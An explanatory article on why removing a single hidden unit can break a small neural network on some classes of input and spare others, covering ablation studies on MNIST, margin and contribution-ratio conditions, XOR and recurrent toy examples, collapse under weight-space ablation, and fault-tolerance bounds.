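# Critical hidden units: why removing one can break a small neural network on some inputs and spare the rest

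## What it means to remove a hidden unit, and a network in which it happens

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the brightness values of an image, into an answer, such as the digit the image shows. Its *hidden units* sit between the input and the output. Each one computes a number from what it receives and passes that number on. A researcher can switch off a single hidden unit in a finished network, leave the rest unchanged, and count the answers that change. Few answers tend to change in a large network, but many can change in a small one, with the network getting nearly every example of one or two kinds of input wrong while still getting most other kinds right. A unit whose removal has this effect is a *critical unit*.

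Researchers remove units because they have few other direct ways to find out what a part of a network does. An engineer can read the source code of ordinary software, but a trained network consists of thousands or billions of numbers that nobody chose, and the meaning of any one of them is seldom apparent. Biologists have long studied living things by disabling a part and watching what fails. This method is easy to apply to networks, but deciding what to conclude from the failures is harder.

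### A network with one hidden layer

In the simplest case the input is a list of numbers, $x_1$ to $x_n$. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels gives 784 of them. Each hidden unit has one *weight* for every input number. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the *bias*, and puts the sum through an *activation function*. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The *activation* of hidden unit $j$ is then

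$$h_j = \max(0,\; w_{j1}x_1 + \dots + w_{jn}x_n + b_j).$$

Suppose a unit has two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and no bias. For the inputs 4 and 1, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the activation is 1. For the inputs 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0 and the unit has no influence on the answer.

A second set of weights turns the activations into scores, one for each possible answer:

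$$s_k = v_{k1}h_1 + \dots + v_{km}h_m + c_k.$$

The network outputs the answer with the highest score. A network that gives only yes-or-no answers can use one score and a threshold. Activity in unit $j$ raises the score for answer $k$ if the outgoing weight $v_{kj}$ is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. One unit can therefore raise the score for "4" and lower the score for "3" on the same image. Networks with several hidden layers repeat the middle step, using the activations of each hidden layer as the inputs to the next.

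A training program sets these weights, starting from random values and using a large collection of examples with known answers. A formula called the *loss* gives a high number when the scores favour wrong answers and a low number when they favour right ones. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. It moves all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats this many thousands of times, a procedure called *gradient descent*. The procedure doesn't assign a role to any particular unit, and a second run from different random values will usually end with different weights and a different division of work among the units. After training, the researchers measure accuracy on a *test set*, which consists of examples kept out of training.

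### Ablation, pruning and dropout

*Ablation* means removing a unit from a trained network by holding its activation at a fixed value whatever the input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) use the word this way in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. The value is usually zero, which deletes the term $v_{kj}h_j$ from every score. Morcos and colleagues also tried the unit's average activation, but this did more damage than zero in their networks, even though it gives the later layers a typical value. They used zero from then on.

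The other weights stay frozen. The network gets no chance to adapt to the loss, so an ablation measures how much the network, exactly as training left it, depends on the unit. The term comes from biology, where researchers have long destroyed small regions of animal brains to see which abilities go with them. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, point out that neuroscientists cannot match the precision available in a network. A programmer can delete exactly one unit, test the network on thousands of inputs, put the unit back and go on to the next. (Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" for something looser, where the researchers leave out a component of a system's design and train the whole thing again without it. That experiment answers a different question.)

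Two other procedures also remove units and are easily confused with ablation. Engineers use *pruning* to save memory and computing time. They rank the parts of a network by estimated importance, delete the least important, and usually retrain the rest so that the remaining weights can compensate for the loss. An ablation study removes important and unimportant units alike in order to tell them apart. Retraining also changes what the result means, because a network that collapses immediately after losing a unit may perform well without it after further training.

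In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) proposed dropping a random selection of units, along with their connections, while the network trains. The selection changes constantly, and the finished network uses all of its units. Dropout is meant to curb overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples well and new ones badly, by stopping units from "co-adapting", or becoming useful only alongside particular other units. The weights can adjust to each absence under dropout but not under ablation, although a network trained with dropout may well withstand ablation better later.

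### A network with one very expensive unit

The clearest published example of a critical unit comes from Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network classified 94.64% of the test images correctly. It had no biases, so they could remove a unit by setting all its incoming weights to zero. The unit's weighted sum was then zero for every image, and it passed nothing on. They removed the units of the first hidden layer one at a time and in pairs, and recorded the change in accuracy overall and for each digit.

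Removing unit 12, one of the network's twenty hidden units, lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, from about 95% to about 50%. On 10,000 images, that is about 4,450 more errors. The smallest drop, 1.4 points, came from removing unit 6. The unit numbers are only labels, so unit 12 in another network would not correspond to this one.

The overall figure for unit 12 averages losses that vary widely across digits. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on most of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by about 30 points on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 points on 0, 2, 3 and 5.

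| Unit removed | Overall loss of accuracy | Where the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | Over 80 points on most of 1, 4, 7 and 9; about 30 on 6 and 8; under 10 on 0, 2, 3 and 5 |
| 19 | Not a general failure | Mainly digit 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect overall |

The *vulnerable set* of a hidden unit consists of the images that the network classifies correctly with the unit and incorrectly without it. Removing the unit can also correct some images that the network had misclassified, so the fall in accuracy is the share of images in the vulnerable set minus the share corrected. A loss of 80 points on a digit therefore means that at least 80% of the test images of that digit are in the vulnerable set. By this measure, unit 12 is critical for several digits. Removing unit 19 mainly hurt digit 1, which the loss of unit 12 also damages. Critical units and the groups of inputs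 that depend on them therefore need not match one to one.

When Meyes and colleagues removed unit 3, accuracy on digit 5 went up, and it went up again when they removed units 5 and 10 together. A unit that helps with most digits can still add to the wrong score on some images, so removing it may correct the network's answer on images it had narrowly misread. A year later, the same group found a similar effect in a network trained on pictures of clothing, where removing a few units improved accuracy on one class. They suggest that ablation might be used to fine-tune a network after training. That would need care, since a removal chosen for its effect on the test images might not help on other images.

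If units worked independently, removing two of them would cause a loss roughly equal to the sum of their separate losses. The joint loss was greater than that for some pairs: units 4 and 16, units 12 and 19, and units 5 and 10. Removing the last pair also improved results on one digit. A larger joint loss can arise when either unit is enough to keep an answer correct, so the harm appears only when both are gone. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a paper about units that respond to one class of image, cites the 2019 study to support its warning that overlap between units can make single removals misleading. A unit may still contribute to the network even if removing it alone causes only a small loss, because the remaining units may be able to make up for its absence.

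Meyes and colleagues also found that removing a unit tended to do more damage the more the distribution of its incoming weights had shifted during training. The size of its weights was less closely related to the damage. The correlation with the shift is only for total damage, and it does not show which digits will be affected.

### How far one network can be trusted

All the detailed results above come from a single trained network. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more, but only to check the correlation with weight changes and how the damage spread over the classes, and that spread differed from one network to the next. So the study shows that ordinary training can produce a unit like unit 12. It doesn't estimate how often this happens or give reason to think that 1, 4, 7 and 9 are usually the digits at risk.

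The network was also weak for its task. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (2020) reports that logistic regression, which computes its scores straight from the pixels with no hidden units, gets about 94% on MNIST, while ordinary networks with hidden layers get over 99%. At 94.64%, the network with unit 12 did barely better than logistic regression and made more than five times as many errors as a typical network with hidden layers. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it limits what one can infer about networks with spare capacity. The same group turned to a much larger network in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020). That network reached 99.0% on MNIST, and removing a tenth of the units in a layer changed its accuracy only marginally.

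In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that large losses from removing a single unit are not peculiar to one training run. They trained MNIST networks from ten different random starts, with only five units in each of three hidden layers, and reached 95.5% test accuracy. They then held each unit in those layers at zero in turn, which reduced accuracy by an average of 2.8% to 16.9%, depending on the layer. These figures are averages over all the units in a layer, so they are not directly comparable with the 44.5-point loss from removing the worst unit of the earlier network. They also don't show whether the errors were concentrated on one digit or spread over all ten. They do show that a substantial loss from removing one unit is common in narrow layers.

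The first thing to explain is why removing unit 12 severely harms the network's performance on 4s but barely affects its performance on 3s. Every image passes through the same twenty units, and the same one is removed for all of them.

Unit 12 may detect the long downstroke that the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 tend to have, but this is a guess. The accuracy figures would fit just as well if unit 12 responded to some mixture of pixels that has no name, or if the other nineteen units depended on its output for a different reason on each of those digits.

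This fragility may not matter in practice, because people who use a digit classifier don't delete unit 12. We don't yet know whether a network that breaks so badly under ablation is also more likely to fail on the smudged, slanted and unfamiliar handwriting that users give it.

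## Why the failure is total on some inputs and absent on others

Removing a hidden unit shifts the network's score by a different amount on each input, but the answer changes only when the shift carries the score across the decision threshold. If that happens on nearly every 4 and hardly any 3, the network fails on almost all 4s while its accuracy on 3s barely changes.

### The margin condition

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single score,

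$$s(x) = b + \sum_j a_j h_j(x),$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$ on input $x$, $a_j$ is the unit's outgoing weight and $b$ is a constant. The network answers "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. Write the right answer as a label $y$, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The product $y\,s(x)$ is the *margin*. It is positive exactly when the network is right, and its size is the distance between the score and the threshold.

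Zero ablation of unit $j$ deletes the term $a_j h_j(x)$, so the margin falls by $y\,a_j h_j(x)$. This amount is the unit's *contribution* on that input. A correct answer becomes wrong exactly when the contribution exceeds the margin:

$$y\,a_j h_j(x) > y\,s(x).$$

The *contribution ratio* is the unit's contribution divided by the margin. Removing the unit flips the answer when this ratio is above 1. At exactly 1, the score lands on the threshold and the network gives no answer.

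Suppose a thousand inputs of one kind all have a margin of 2, and one unit contributes 1.9 to each margin. Deleting the unit reduces every margin to 0.1, but all the answers stay correct. If the unit contributes 2.1 instead, all thousand answers fail. Real inputs vary more, and the share of correct answers lost in a group is the share whose ratio of contribution to margin is above 1. But inputs of the same kind tend to produce similar activations and scores, so their ratios can easily all be above 1 or all be below it. A modest difference between two groups can therefore make the network lose every correct answer in one and none in the other.

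The margin is also the sum of all the contributions plus $y\,b$, so a ratio above 1 means that the bias and the other units together favour the wrong answer. Whether the ratio exceeds 1 therefore depends on the rest of the network as much as on unit $j$. For example, removing a contribution of 5 leaves the answer correct when the margin is 8, but removing a contribution of 0.3 makes it wrong when the margin is 0.2.

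Large scores alone don't protect an answer when a unit is removed. Doubling all the outgoing weights and the bias doubles every margin, but it also doubles every unit's contribution. The ratio of contribution to margin stays the same, so the same answers fail.

ReLU units add an exact form of immunity. The region where such a unit outputs zero has a flat boundary: a straight line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three. On one side of it the activation is already zero, so zero ablation changes nothing at all. (Each side is half of the input space, but not necessarily half of the data. The unit's own bias can push the boundary so far that nearly all the inputs fall on one side.)

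A ReLU activation is never negative, so the sign of a ReLU unit's contribution to the margin depends only on the label and the outgoing weight. When active, a unit with a positive outgoing weight raises the margin of a "yes" input and lowers the margin of a "no" input. In a network with one score, deleting a ReLU unit that feeds the score directly can therefore break correct answers for only one class, even if the unit is equally active on both.

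### Two units that compute XOR

The smallest useful example is XOR, short for "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, a recap of the textbook chapter that uses the example, explains why a linear model cannot compute it. The two inputs with answer 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Two ReLU units are enough:

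$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The network answers 1 if the output exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Unit 1 counts the inputs that are 1. Unit 2 is active only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count.

The ablation results in the table are the present author's own arithmetic.

| Input | Right answer | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Intact output | $h_2$ set to 0 | $h_1$ set to 0 | $h_1$ set to 1 |
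|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, wrong |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2, wrong | −2 | −1 |

With the threshold counted as a bias of −0.5, the margin is 0.5 on all four inputs. Removing unit 2 breaks only (1,1), where it contributes 2 and its ratio is 4. It is inactive on the other three inputs. Removing unit 1 breaks (0,1) and (1,0), where its ratio is 2. On (1,1), unit 1 pushes the output toward the wrong answer, with a contribution of −2, so removing it raises the margin from 0.5 to 2.5. Neither unit is active on (0,0), where the threshold alone gives the right answer.

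Both units are therefore critical, and removing each one makes the network fail on every input in a different group. The margins are identical on all four inputs, so they cannot be used to predict which inputs will fail.

### The replacement value decides which inputs fail

If a researcher holds the unit at some value $r$ other than zero, the score falls by $a_j(h_j(x) - r)$, and a correct answer fails when

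$$y\,a_j\,(h_j(x) - r) > y\,s(x).$$

The effect now depends on how far the unit's activation on this input is from the replacement value $r$. If $r$ is not zero, the replacement can change the output even on inputs where the unit is silent.

In the XOR network, the average of $h_1$ over the four inputs is 1. Holding unit 1 at that average breaks only (0,0), where $h_1$ is normally 0. The two inputs that failed under zero ablation survive because $h_1$ was already 1 on them. Which inputs need unit 1 therefore depends on the replacement value. Under zero ablation the unit is needed when exactly one input is 1, and under mean ablation it is needed when neither is.

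Replacing $h_1$ with a constant always breaks at least one of the four inputs, and the constant determines which. A value below 0.5 breaks (0,1) and (1,0), one between 0.5 and 2.5 breaks (0,0), and one above 2.5 breaks (0,0) and (1,1). With $h_1$ fixed, the output can only fall or stay level as $x_1 + x_2$ grows, but XOR has to rise and then fall, so the network needs unit 1 whatever the constant.

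Holding a unit at its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. The average of $h_2$ is 0.25, and holding unit 2 there leaves (1,1) wrong and puts (0,1) and (1,0) exactly on the threshold, which is worse than deleting the unit. This makes it less surprising that Morcos and colleagues found the mean more damaging than zero in their networks, though those networks were much larger and the cause there may be different.

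### Several possible answers

A digit classifier has ten scores and no single threshold, so what counts is the gap between the correct digit's score, $s_c$, and each rival score, $s_k$. Deleting unit $j$ lowers the correct score by $v_{cj}h_j$ and the rival by $v_{kj}h_j$. A correct answer fails when, for at least one rival $k$,

$$(v_{cj} - v_{kj})\,h_j(x) > s_c(x) - s_k(x).$$

Only the difference between the two weights matters. Removing a unit that raises all ten scores equally changes no answers, however active the unit is.

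If a ReLU unit feeds the scores directly and has a lower outgoing weight to the score for "3" than to any other score, deleting it lowers every rival score at least as much as the score for "3", so no correctly classified 3 can fail. The digits with the highest outgoing weights from the unit are most at risk. There may be several of them, so one unit can be critical for four digits even if nothing in the images links the four.

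The margin is now the gap between the correct score and its closest rival, and the closest rival may change when the unit is removed. Suppose the correct score is 5 and two rivals have 4 and 2. The unit adds 3.5 to the correct score, 3.5 to the closer rival and nothing to the other. Removing it leaves 1.5, 0.5 and 2. The gap to the original runner-up is still 1, so the unit's contribution measured against that rival alone is zero, yet the network now gives the answer that originally ranked third.

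*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) addresses the same obstacle in studying what networks learn. With two classes, the expected margin of a network with one hidden layer is the sum of its units' expected margins. With more classes, the margin involves a maximum over the wrong answers, which does not split into a sum. The paper therefore uses a class-weighted margin, which replaces the maximum with a weighted average over the wrong answers, restoring the sum and making the mathematics tractable. This margin is too lenient for predicting failure after ablation, because the network fails if even one wrong answer scores above the correct one, however low the average.

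Engineers who study hardware faults have derived nearly the same condition for a different purpose. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019) considers an attacker who alters one stored number in a network. If the attack changes a hidden unit's activation, each score changes by the change in activation times the unit's outgoing weight to that score. The network tolerates the fault as long as the correct score still exceeds all the others. Ablation is the case in which the change sets the activation to zero.

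### Units in earlier layers

All these formulas are for a unit that feeds the scores directly. In the network that Meyes and colleagues trained, unit 12 reached the scores only through the second hidden layer, so removing it changed what the units in that layer computed.

Suppose a unit has activation $u = 3$ on some input, and a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - u)$. The later unit outputs 0 because 1 − 3 is negative, and small changes to $u$ don't affect it. By any local measure, the connection has no effect on this input. But deleting the earlier unit sets $u$ to 0, which raises the later unit's activation to 1. If the later unit's outgoing weight is large, this can change the network's answer. The damage comes from activity caused by the removal, which has no corresponding term in the intact network's score.

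In a feedforward network, removing a unit at any depth still has no effect on inputs for which that unit outputs zero. The one-class rule does not hold for early units, because later weights can make the removal raise or lower a class's score. To find the vulnerable set for an early unit, a researcher has to run the network again without it. For a layer of 20 units and a test set of 10,000 images, that means 200,000 runs, which take little computation because the network is small.

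There are ways to avoid the runs, at the price of knowing less. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) bounds the number of units that a network with one hidden layer can lose while its output stays within a permitted error $\varepsilon$ of a target function. If the intact network is already within a smaller error $\varepsilon'$ and the largest outgoing weight is $w_m$, then any set of

$$N_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_m}$$

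units can fail safely, provided no activation can exceed 1. With 0.3 of error to spare and a largest weight of 0.05, the network can lose any six. If the largest weight is greater than the spare error, the formula no longer guarantees survival after even one loss. The spare error has the same role here as the margin above.

*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) takes a similar approach to several layers, bounding how much each layer can amplify an error from the one before. Calculating this bound requires only the weights and the layout, whereas testing every combination of lost units would take a number of runs that grows explosively with the number of units. But both bounds assume the worst possible input, so neither can predict that a network will fail on 4s but not on 3s.

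The network may still classify 3s correctly without unit 12 because the unit barely activates on them, because it raises the scores for other digits as much as the score for 3, or because the score for 3 leads the others by a wide margin. Distinguishing these explanations would require the activations and scores for individual images.

### A recurrent network with two units

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its hidden activations back into itself at every step. The same unit is therefore an early unit at one step and a late unit at the next, which makes it easy to compare the two kinds of removal. *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), with between 8 and 1,408 trained parameters each. One network reads two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and reports the position of the second-largest, which in this case is the smaller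 one. The trained network has two hidden units and makes about one mistake in 13,000. After working out how it operates, ARC wrote a version by hand that makes no mistakes.

At the first step the units of the hand-built network compute

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0),$$

so that between them they store $x_0$ as $p - q$. At the second step they compute

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - p + q) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q - x_1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1).$$

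The score for position 0 is $u_1 - u_2$ and the score for position 1 is $u_2 - u_1$. If $x_1$ is larger, only unit 1 is active and the network picks position 0. If $x_0$ is larger, only unit 2 is active and the network picks position 1.

ARC's post gives no ablation results for this network. Those that follow are the present author's own calculation from its weights.

Deleting unit 1 from the final state, with the first step unchanged, affects the network only when $x_1$ is above $x_0$. Unit 1 is then the only active unit, so deleting it makes both scores zero and the network has a tie. When $x_0$ is above $x_1$, unit 1 is already inactive and nothing changes. If the two numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, such as the Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs that ARC uses, the ties cover exactly half of the inputs. The contribution ratio is exactly 1 on that half and 0 on the other.

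If we delete unit 1 at both steps, the first half still ties. The network also can no longer store a positive $x_0$, because unit 1 did that at the first step, so $p$ is 0 when it should equal $x_0$. Unit 2 then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$ instead of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. The answer is still correct if $x_1$ is negative, though with a smaller gap, but if $x_1$ is positive, unit 2 outputs 0 and the network ties again.

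| Order of the inputs | Share of Gaussian inputs | Unit 1 deleted from the final state | Unit 1 deleted at both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > x_0$ | 1/2 | Tie | Tie |
| $x_0 > x_1 > 0$ | 1/8 | Correct | Tie |
| $x_0 > 0 > x_1$ | 1/4 | Correct | Correct, with a smaller gap |
| $0 > x_0 > x_1$ | 1/8 | Correct | Correct |

The ties now cover 5/8 of the inputs. Simply subtracting unit 1's direct contribution from the scores would miss the extra eighth. On those inputs, unit 1 is inactive in the final state, so it contributes nothing directly to the scores, and the answer depends entirely on unit 2. But unit 2 depends on what unit 1 stored one step earlier.

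When two scores tie, the measured accuracy depends on how the program breaks the tie. Many programs pick the first of two equal scores, so they answer "position 0" in every tie. After deletion from the final state, that answer happens to be right every time, and measured accuracy stays at 100% even though the network has lost all information about half of its inputs. A program that picks the last of two equal scores would record 50% for the same ablated network. Exact ties are a peculiarity of hand-built weights, and the fractions above apply only to the hand-built version. Still, anyone who ablates a small network without biases should check the scores as well as the accuracy.

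### When two kinds of input collapse into one

The margin condition determines whether an answer changes, but when there are several possible answers, it doesn't determine which one the network gives instead. Often the wrong answers after an ablation are all wrong in the same way. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) offers an explanation for networks that apply one rule to some inputs and another rule to the rest. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its experiments use small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Khemais removes selected directions from the output of attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence, and of MLPs, which are blocks of ordinary hidden units. These components are larger than single hidden units, but the algebra carries over because it starts from the same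 kind of sum.

In his main experiments, a network reads three key-value pairs of symbols, followed by a marker and one more symbol, and must return the value for the right key. Under marker A the last symbol is the key, but under marker B it stands for the key according to a fixed substitution table, and the network has to reverse the substitution before it looks up the value. The score $s$ is positive when the network follows the rule for A and negative when it follows the rule for B.

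Khemais takes one input of each kind, $x_A$ and $x_B$, that call for the same final answer and have scores $g_A > 0$ and $g_B < 0$. Removing a set of components subtracts $q(x)$ from the score. His flip criterion is that $x_A$ changes rule exactly when $q(x_A) > g_A$, and $x_B$ exactly when $q(x_B) < g_B$. This is the margin condition, written separately for the two labels.

His collapse theorem gives the circumstances in which both inputs end up with the same score, halfway between the original two. It needs two conditions:

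- The removal is symmetric: the amounts subtracted from the two inputs are equal and opposite.
- Nothing that remains in the network distinguishes the two inputs.

Suppose the scores are 6 and −4, so their midpoint is 1. Removing the unit lowers the first score by 5 and raises the second by 5. Both scores are now 1, so the network applies rule A to both inputs. It still answers $x_A$ correctly, but its answer to $x_B$ is now whatever rule A gives for that input, which is wrong but predictable. Khemais calls such an error deterministic. If the scores were 4 and −6, the midpoint would be −1 and the network would get $x_A$ wrong instead. In both cases, the network fails on the input with the smaller margin. If inputs of kind B always have the smaller margin, the network fails on all of them and still answers every input of kind A correctly.

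The second condition is enough to make exactly one of the two inputs fail. If the rest of the network cannot distinguish them, both get the same score after the removal, and therefore the same answer, which is correct for only one of them. The symmetry condition only places that shared score at the midpoint. This matters for hidden units because removing a ReLU unit that feeds the score directly can never be symmetric. The unit's activations are never negative, so removing it cannot shift the two scores in opposite directions. In the XOR network, for example, unit 2 is inactive on both (0,0) and (0,1). Without unit 1, both inputs get the score that the threshold alone provides, so the network answers 0 to both and gets (0,1) wrong.

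Exact equalities between measured numbers never hold in a trained network, so Khemais also derived a version with tolerances. Let $\bar{s}$ be the midpoint, $\bar{q}$ the average amount removed from the two inputs, and $\Psi$ the difference between their scores that remains after the removal. If

$$|\bar{s}| > |\bar{q}| + \tfrac{1}{2}|\Psi|,$$

both inputs are certain to follow the rule that the midpoint favours. He checked this on five trained transformers with 39 different removals and 120 pairs of inputs for each, or 4,680 cases. The condition held in 10.0% of them. The predicted collapse actually occurred in 44.5%, more than four times as often.

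So the certificate misses most of the collapses it is meant to explain, because $\bar{s}$ is the average of a positive and a negative number and is usually small. Its median size was 8% of the original difference between the two scores, compared with 14% for $\bar{q}$ and 21% for $\Psi$. The condition is better at ranking removals. For removals where it held for fewer than 5% of the pairs, an average of 32% of the pairs collapsed. For those where it held for more than 25%, the average was 88%.

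In one of the five networks, removing a single direction from one attention head made the network give the wrong answer that rule B predicts on 93% of the A inputs, while it still got 96.3% of the B inputs right. When Khemais also removed part of the MLP in the same layer, the network got 99.7% of the A inputs right but gave the wrong answer that rule A predicts on 97.7% of the B inputs. For this larger removal, $|\bar{q}|$ was 6.3 and $|\bar{s}|$ was only 4.2, so the symmetry condition was far from holding. Across the other four networks, the most complete collapse that Khemais found on A inputs ranged from 41% to 87% of them, and on B inputs from 1% to 47%.

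The theory also assumes that the removed components are independent, but they are not when one takes another's output as input. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), a companion preprint, measures the resulting error when a removal spans several layers. It splits the error into a part that arises within each affected layer and a remainder that arises between layers. Over 1,440 measurements on the same five networks, the median total error was 0.30 in units of the score, while the median remainder between layers was 0.59. The two parts often cancelled, so the total can be small even when neither part is.

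He then tried the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, using five pairs of sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received an object. For each pair, he removed the six components that seemed to matter most. The difference between the two scores shrank to between 17% and 40% of its original size on four of the pairs, and to 76% on the fifth.

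## Why small networks have critical units

If we count the bias as one more contribution, the contribution ratios on any input add up to 1. If two units shared the margin equally, each would have a ratio of 0.5, and with twenty units each would have 0.05. Even a small network would then still give the right answer after losing any one unit. Small networks are fragile because their units contribute unequally to the margin, and often in opposite directions. If one unit's ratio is 3, the other ratios must add up to −2, so the network gives the wrong answer without that unit.

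### Ratios with 30 and 100 hidden units

In *Connectionist Dissociations, Confounding Factors and Modularity*, Bullinaria (1999) measured these ratios to find out when a simulated network is large enough to model a damaged brain. His networks had ten inputs, one hidden layer and ten outputs, and every input and target was 0 or 1. They learned 200 regular items, whose outputs were rearrangements of the inputs, and 20 irregular items with random outputs. During training, half of the items of each kind appeared twenty times as often as the other half.

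He divided each hidden unit's contribution to an output by the total that the output received. This is the contribution ratio with the threshold at zero, because the output is 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative. He then compared 10,000 typical ratios from networks with 30 and with 100 hidden units. Very few ratios were above 1 with 100 units, but many were far above 1 with 30. He concluded that removing units with such high ratios would make the outputs fluctuate wildly.

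These ratios all came from the frequent regular items, which the networks learned best. The totals were largest on those items, so ratios above 1 were probably more common on the other items. Bullinaria also used a stricter test than the sign of the total. An output had to be above 0.9 or below 0.1, which requires a total beyond ±2.2. Under that test, removing a unit can cause an error even when its ratio is below 1. For example, removing a contribution of 4 from a total of 6 leaves 2, which fails although the ratio is only 0.67.

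He wrote in 1999 that reliable results need many times the minimum number of hidden units for the task. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), he tracked how the share of patterns affected by ratios above 1, 0.5 and 0.3 fell as he added units, and he raised the estimate to tens or even hundreds of times the minimum. This rule of thumb comes from small artificial tasks and is hard to apply elsewhere because researchers seldom know the minimum.

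The size of the network also affects which inputs fail. In the network with 100 units, the frequent and regular items ended training furthest from the threshold and were the last to fail as Bullinaria removed more and more connections. In smaller networks, a single loss could be large enough to override this pattern, and the damage could fall on any kind of item. Bullinaria regarded such results as artefacts of small scale, because individual units were acting as "modules" in their own right. (His wider argument with Chater about double dissociations, in which two lesions have opposite effects, concerns what such failures reveal about a network's organisation.)

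### Scaling all the weights down together

Researchers who can't run a larger network can multiply all the weights by the same factor below 1 instead of removing units, as Bullinaria proposed. Suppose 100 units contribute a total of 10 to an output. Removing a random half of them leaves about 5, and halving the weights leaves exactly 5.

The two procedures agree much less in a small network. For example, four units might contribute 8, −6, 5 and 3, again a total of 10. Removing two of them at random leaves −3, −1, 2, 8, 11 or 13, depending on the pair. The average is 5, but two of the six totals are negative, which reverses the answer. Scaling always gives 5, so it approximates what would happen in a larger network, where the fluctuations average out.

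For the same reason, it cannot find a critical unit. It is also limited for classifiers, because multiplying the final weights and biases by the same positive factor never changes the sign of a total or the order of the scores. A classifier that picks the highest score would therefore give the same answers as before, although this scaling could cause errors in Bullinaria's networks because of their fixed cut-off at ±2.2. Scaling the earlier layers as well can change a classifier's answers, because it changes the hidden activations. Bullinaria himself warned in 2005 that the method replaces damage in particular places with damage spread over the whole network.

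### What it costs to protect the XOR network

In the XOR network from the previous section, both units are critical, with ratios of 2 for unit 1 and 4 for unit 2 on the inputs that depend on them. The simplest protection is to split each unit into $k$ copies with the same incoming weights, each with $1/k$ of the outgoing weight. This leaves the intact network's output unchanged and gives each copy $1/k$ of the original ratio. The figures below are my own calculations.

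A unit with a ratio of 4 needs five copies, because four would reduce the ratio only to 1, and removing one copy would then leave the score on the threshold. A unit with a ratio of 2 needs three copies. With this method, the network therefore needs eight units in place of two to survive the removal of any one.

Splitting is expensive because it leaves the margins as they were. If we also enlarge the outgoing weights, two copies of each unit are enough:

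| Version | Hidden units | Outgoing weights | Ratio of each copy of unit 1 on (0,1) | Ratio of each copy of unit 2 on (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 and −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Even split | 8 | Three of 1/3, five of −2/5 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Doubled, with larger weights | 4 | Two of 1, two of −4 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

In the last version, the output is 2 on (0,1) and −4 on (1,1). Without one copy of unit 1, the output on (0,1) is 1, which is still above the threshold of 0.5. Without one copy of unit 2, the output on (1,1) is 0, which is still below it. Four units is the minimum, since any arrangement of three ReLU units has at least one whose removal causes an error on this task. The number of units needed for redundancy therefore depends on whether the weights are free to change. A network that has to output exactly 0 or 1 cannot use the four-unit design, but one whose output only has to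 be on the right side of the threshold can.

### What the theory of fault tolerance guarantees

Engineers began to study this problem because they expected to build neural networks directly in hardware, where single units could break. *When Neurons Fail* starts from the observation that if a network has the fewest units that can approximate its target to within a permitted error, it cannot tolerate losing any of them. If it could, the remaining units would form a smaller network that met the same standard, so the original would not have had the fewest possible. For example, both units in the original XOR network must be critical, because no single ReLU unit can compute XOR.

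This argument applies only to networks with the minimal number of units, which trained networks seldom have. Nobody can work out that number without knowing the target function, and researchers train networks because they have only examples of it. The argument also shows only that each unit is needed on at least one input. It gives no reason to expect the failures to cover a whole digit or any other recognisable group.

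In *Complete and partial fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets* (1995), Phatak and Koren studied networks protected by copies of their hidden units, and derived a lower bound on the redundancy needed to tolerate every possible single fault. Fewer than three copies cannot give complete tolerance. The four-unit XOR network needs only two because it only has to survive removals, whereas Phatak and Koren considered parts that stick permanently at some value, which may be the wrong one. Suppose each copy of a unit sends +1 when the right answer is "yes". If one of two copies disappears, the total is still +1. If it sticks at −1, it cancels the other and the total is 0, so a third copy is needed to restore a majority.

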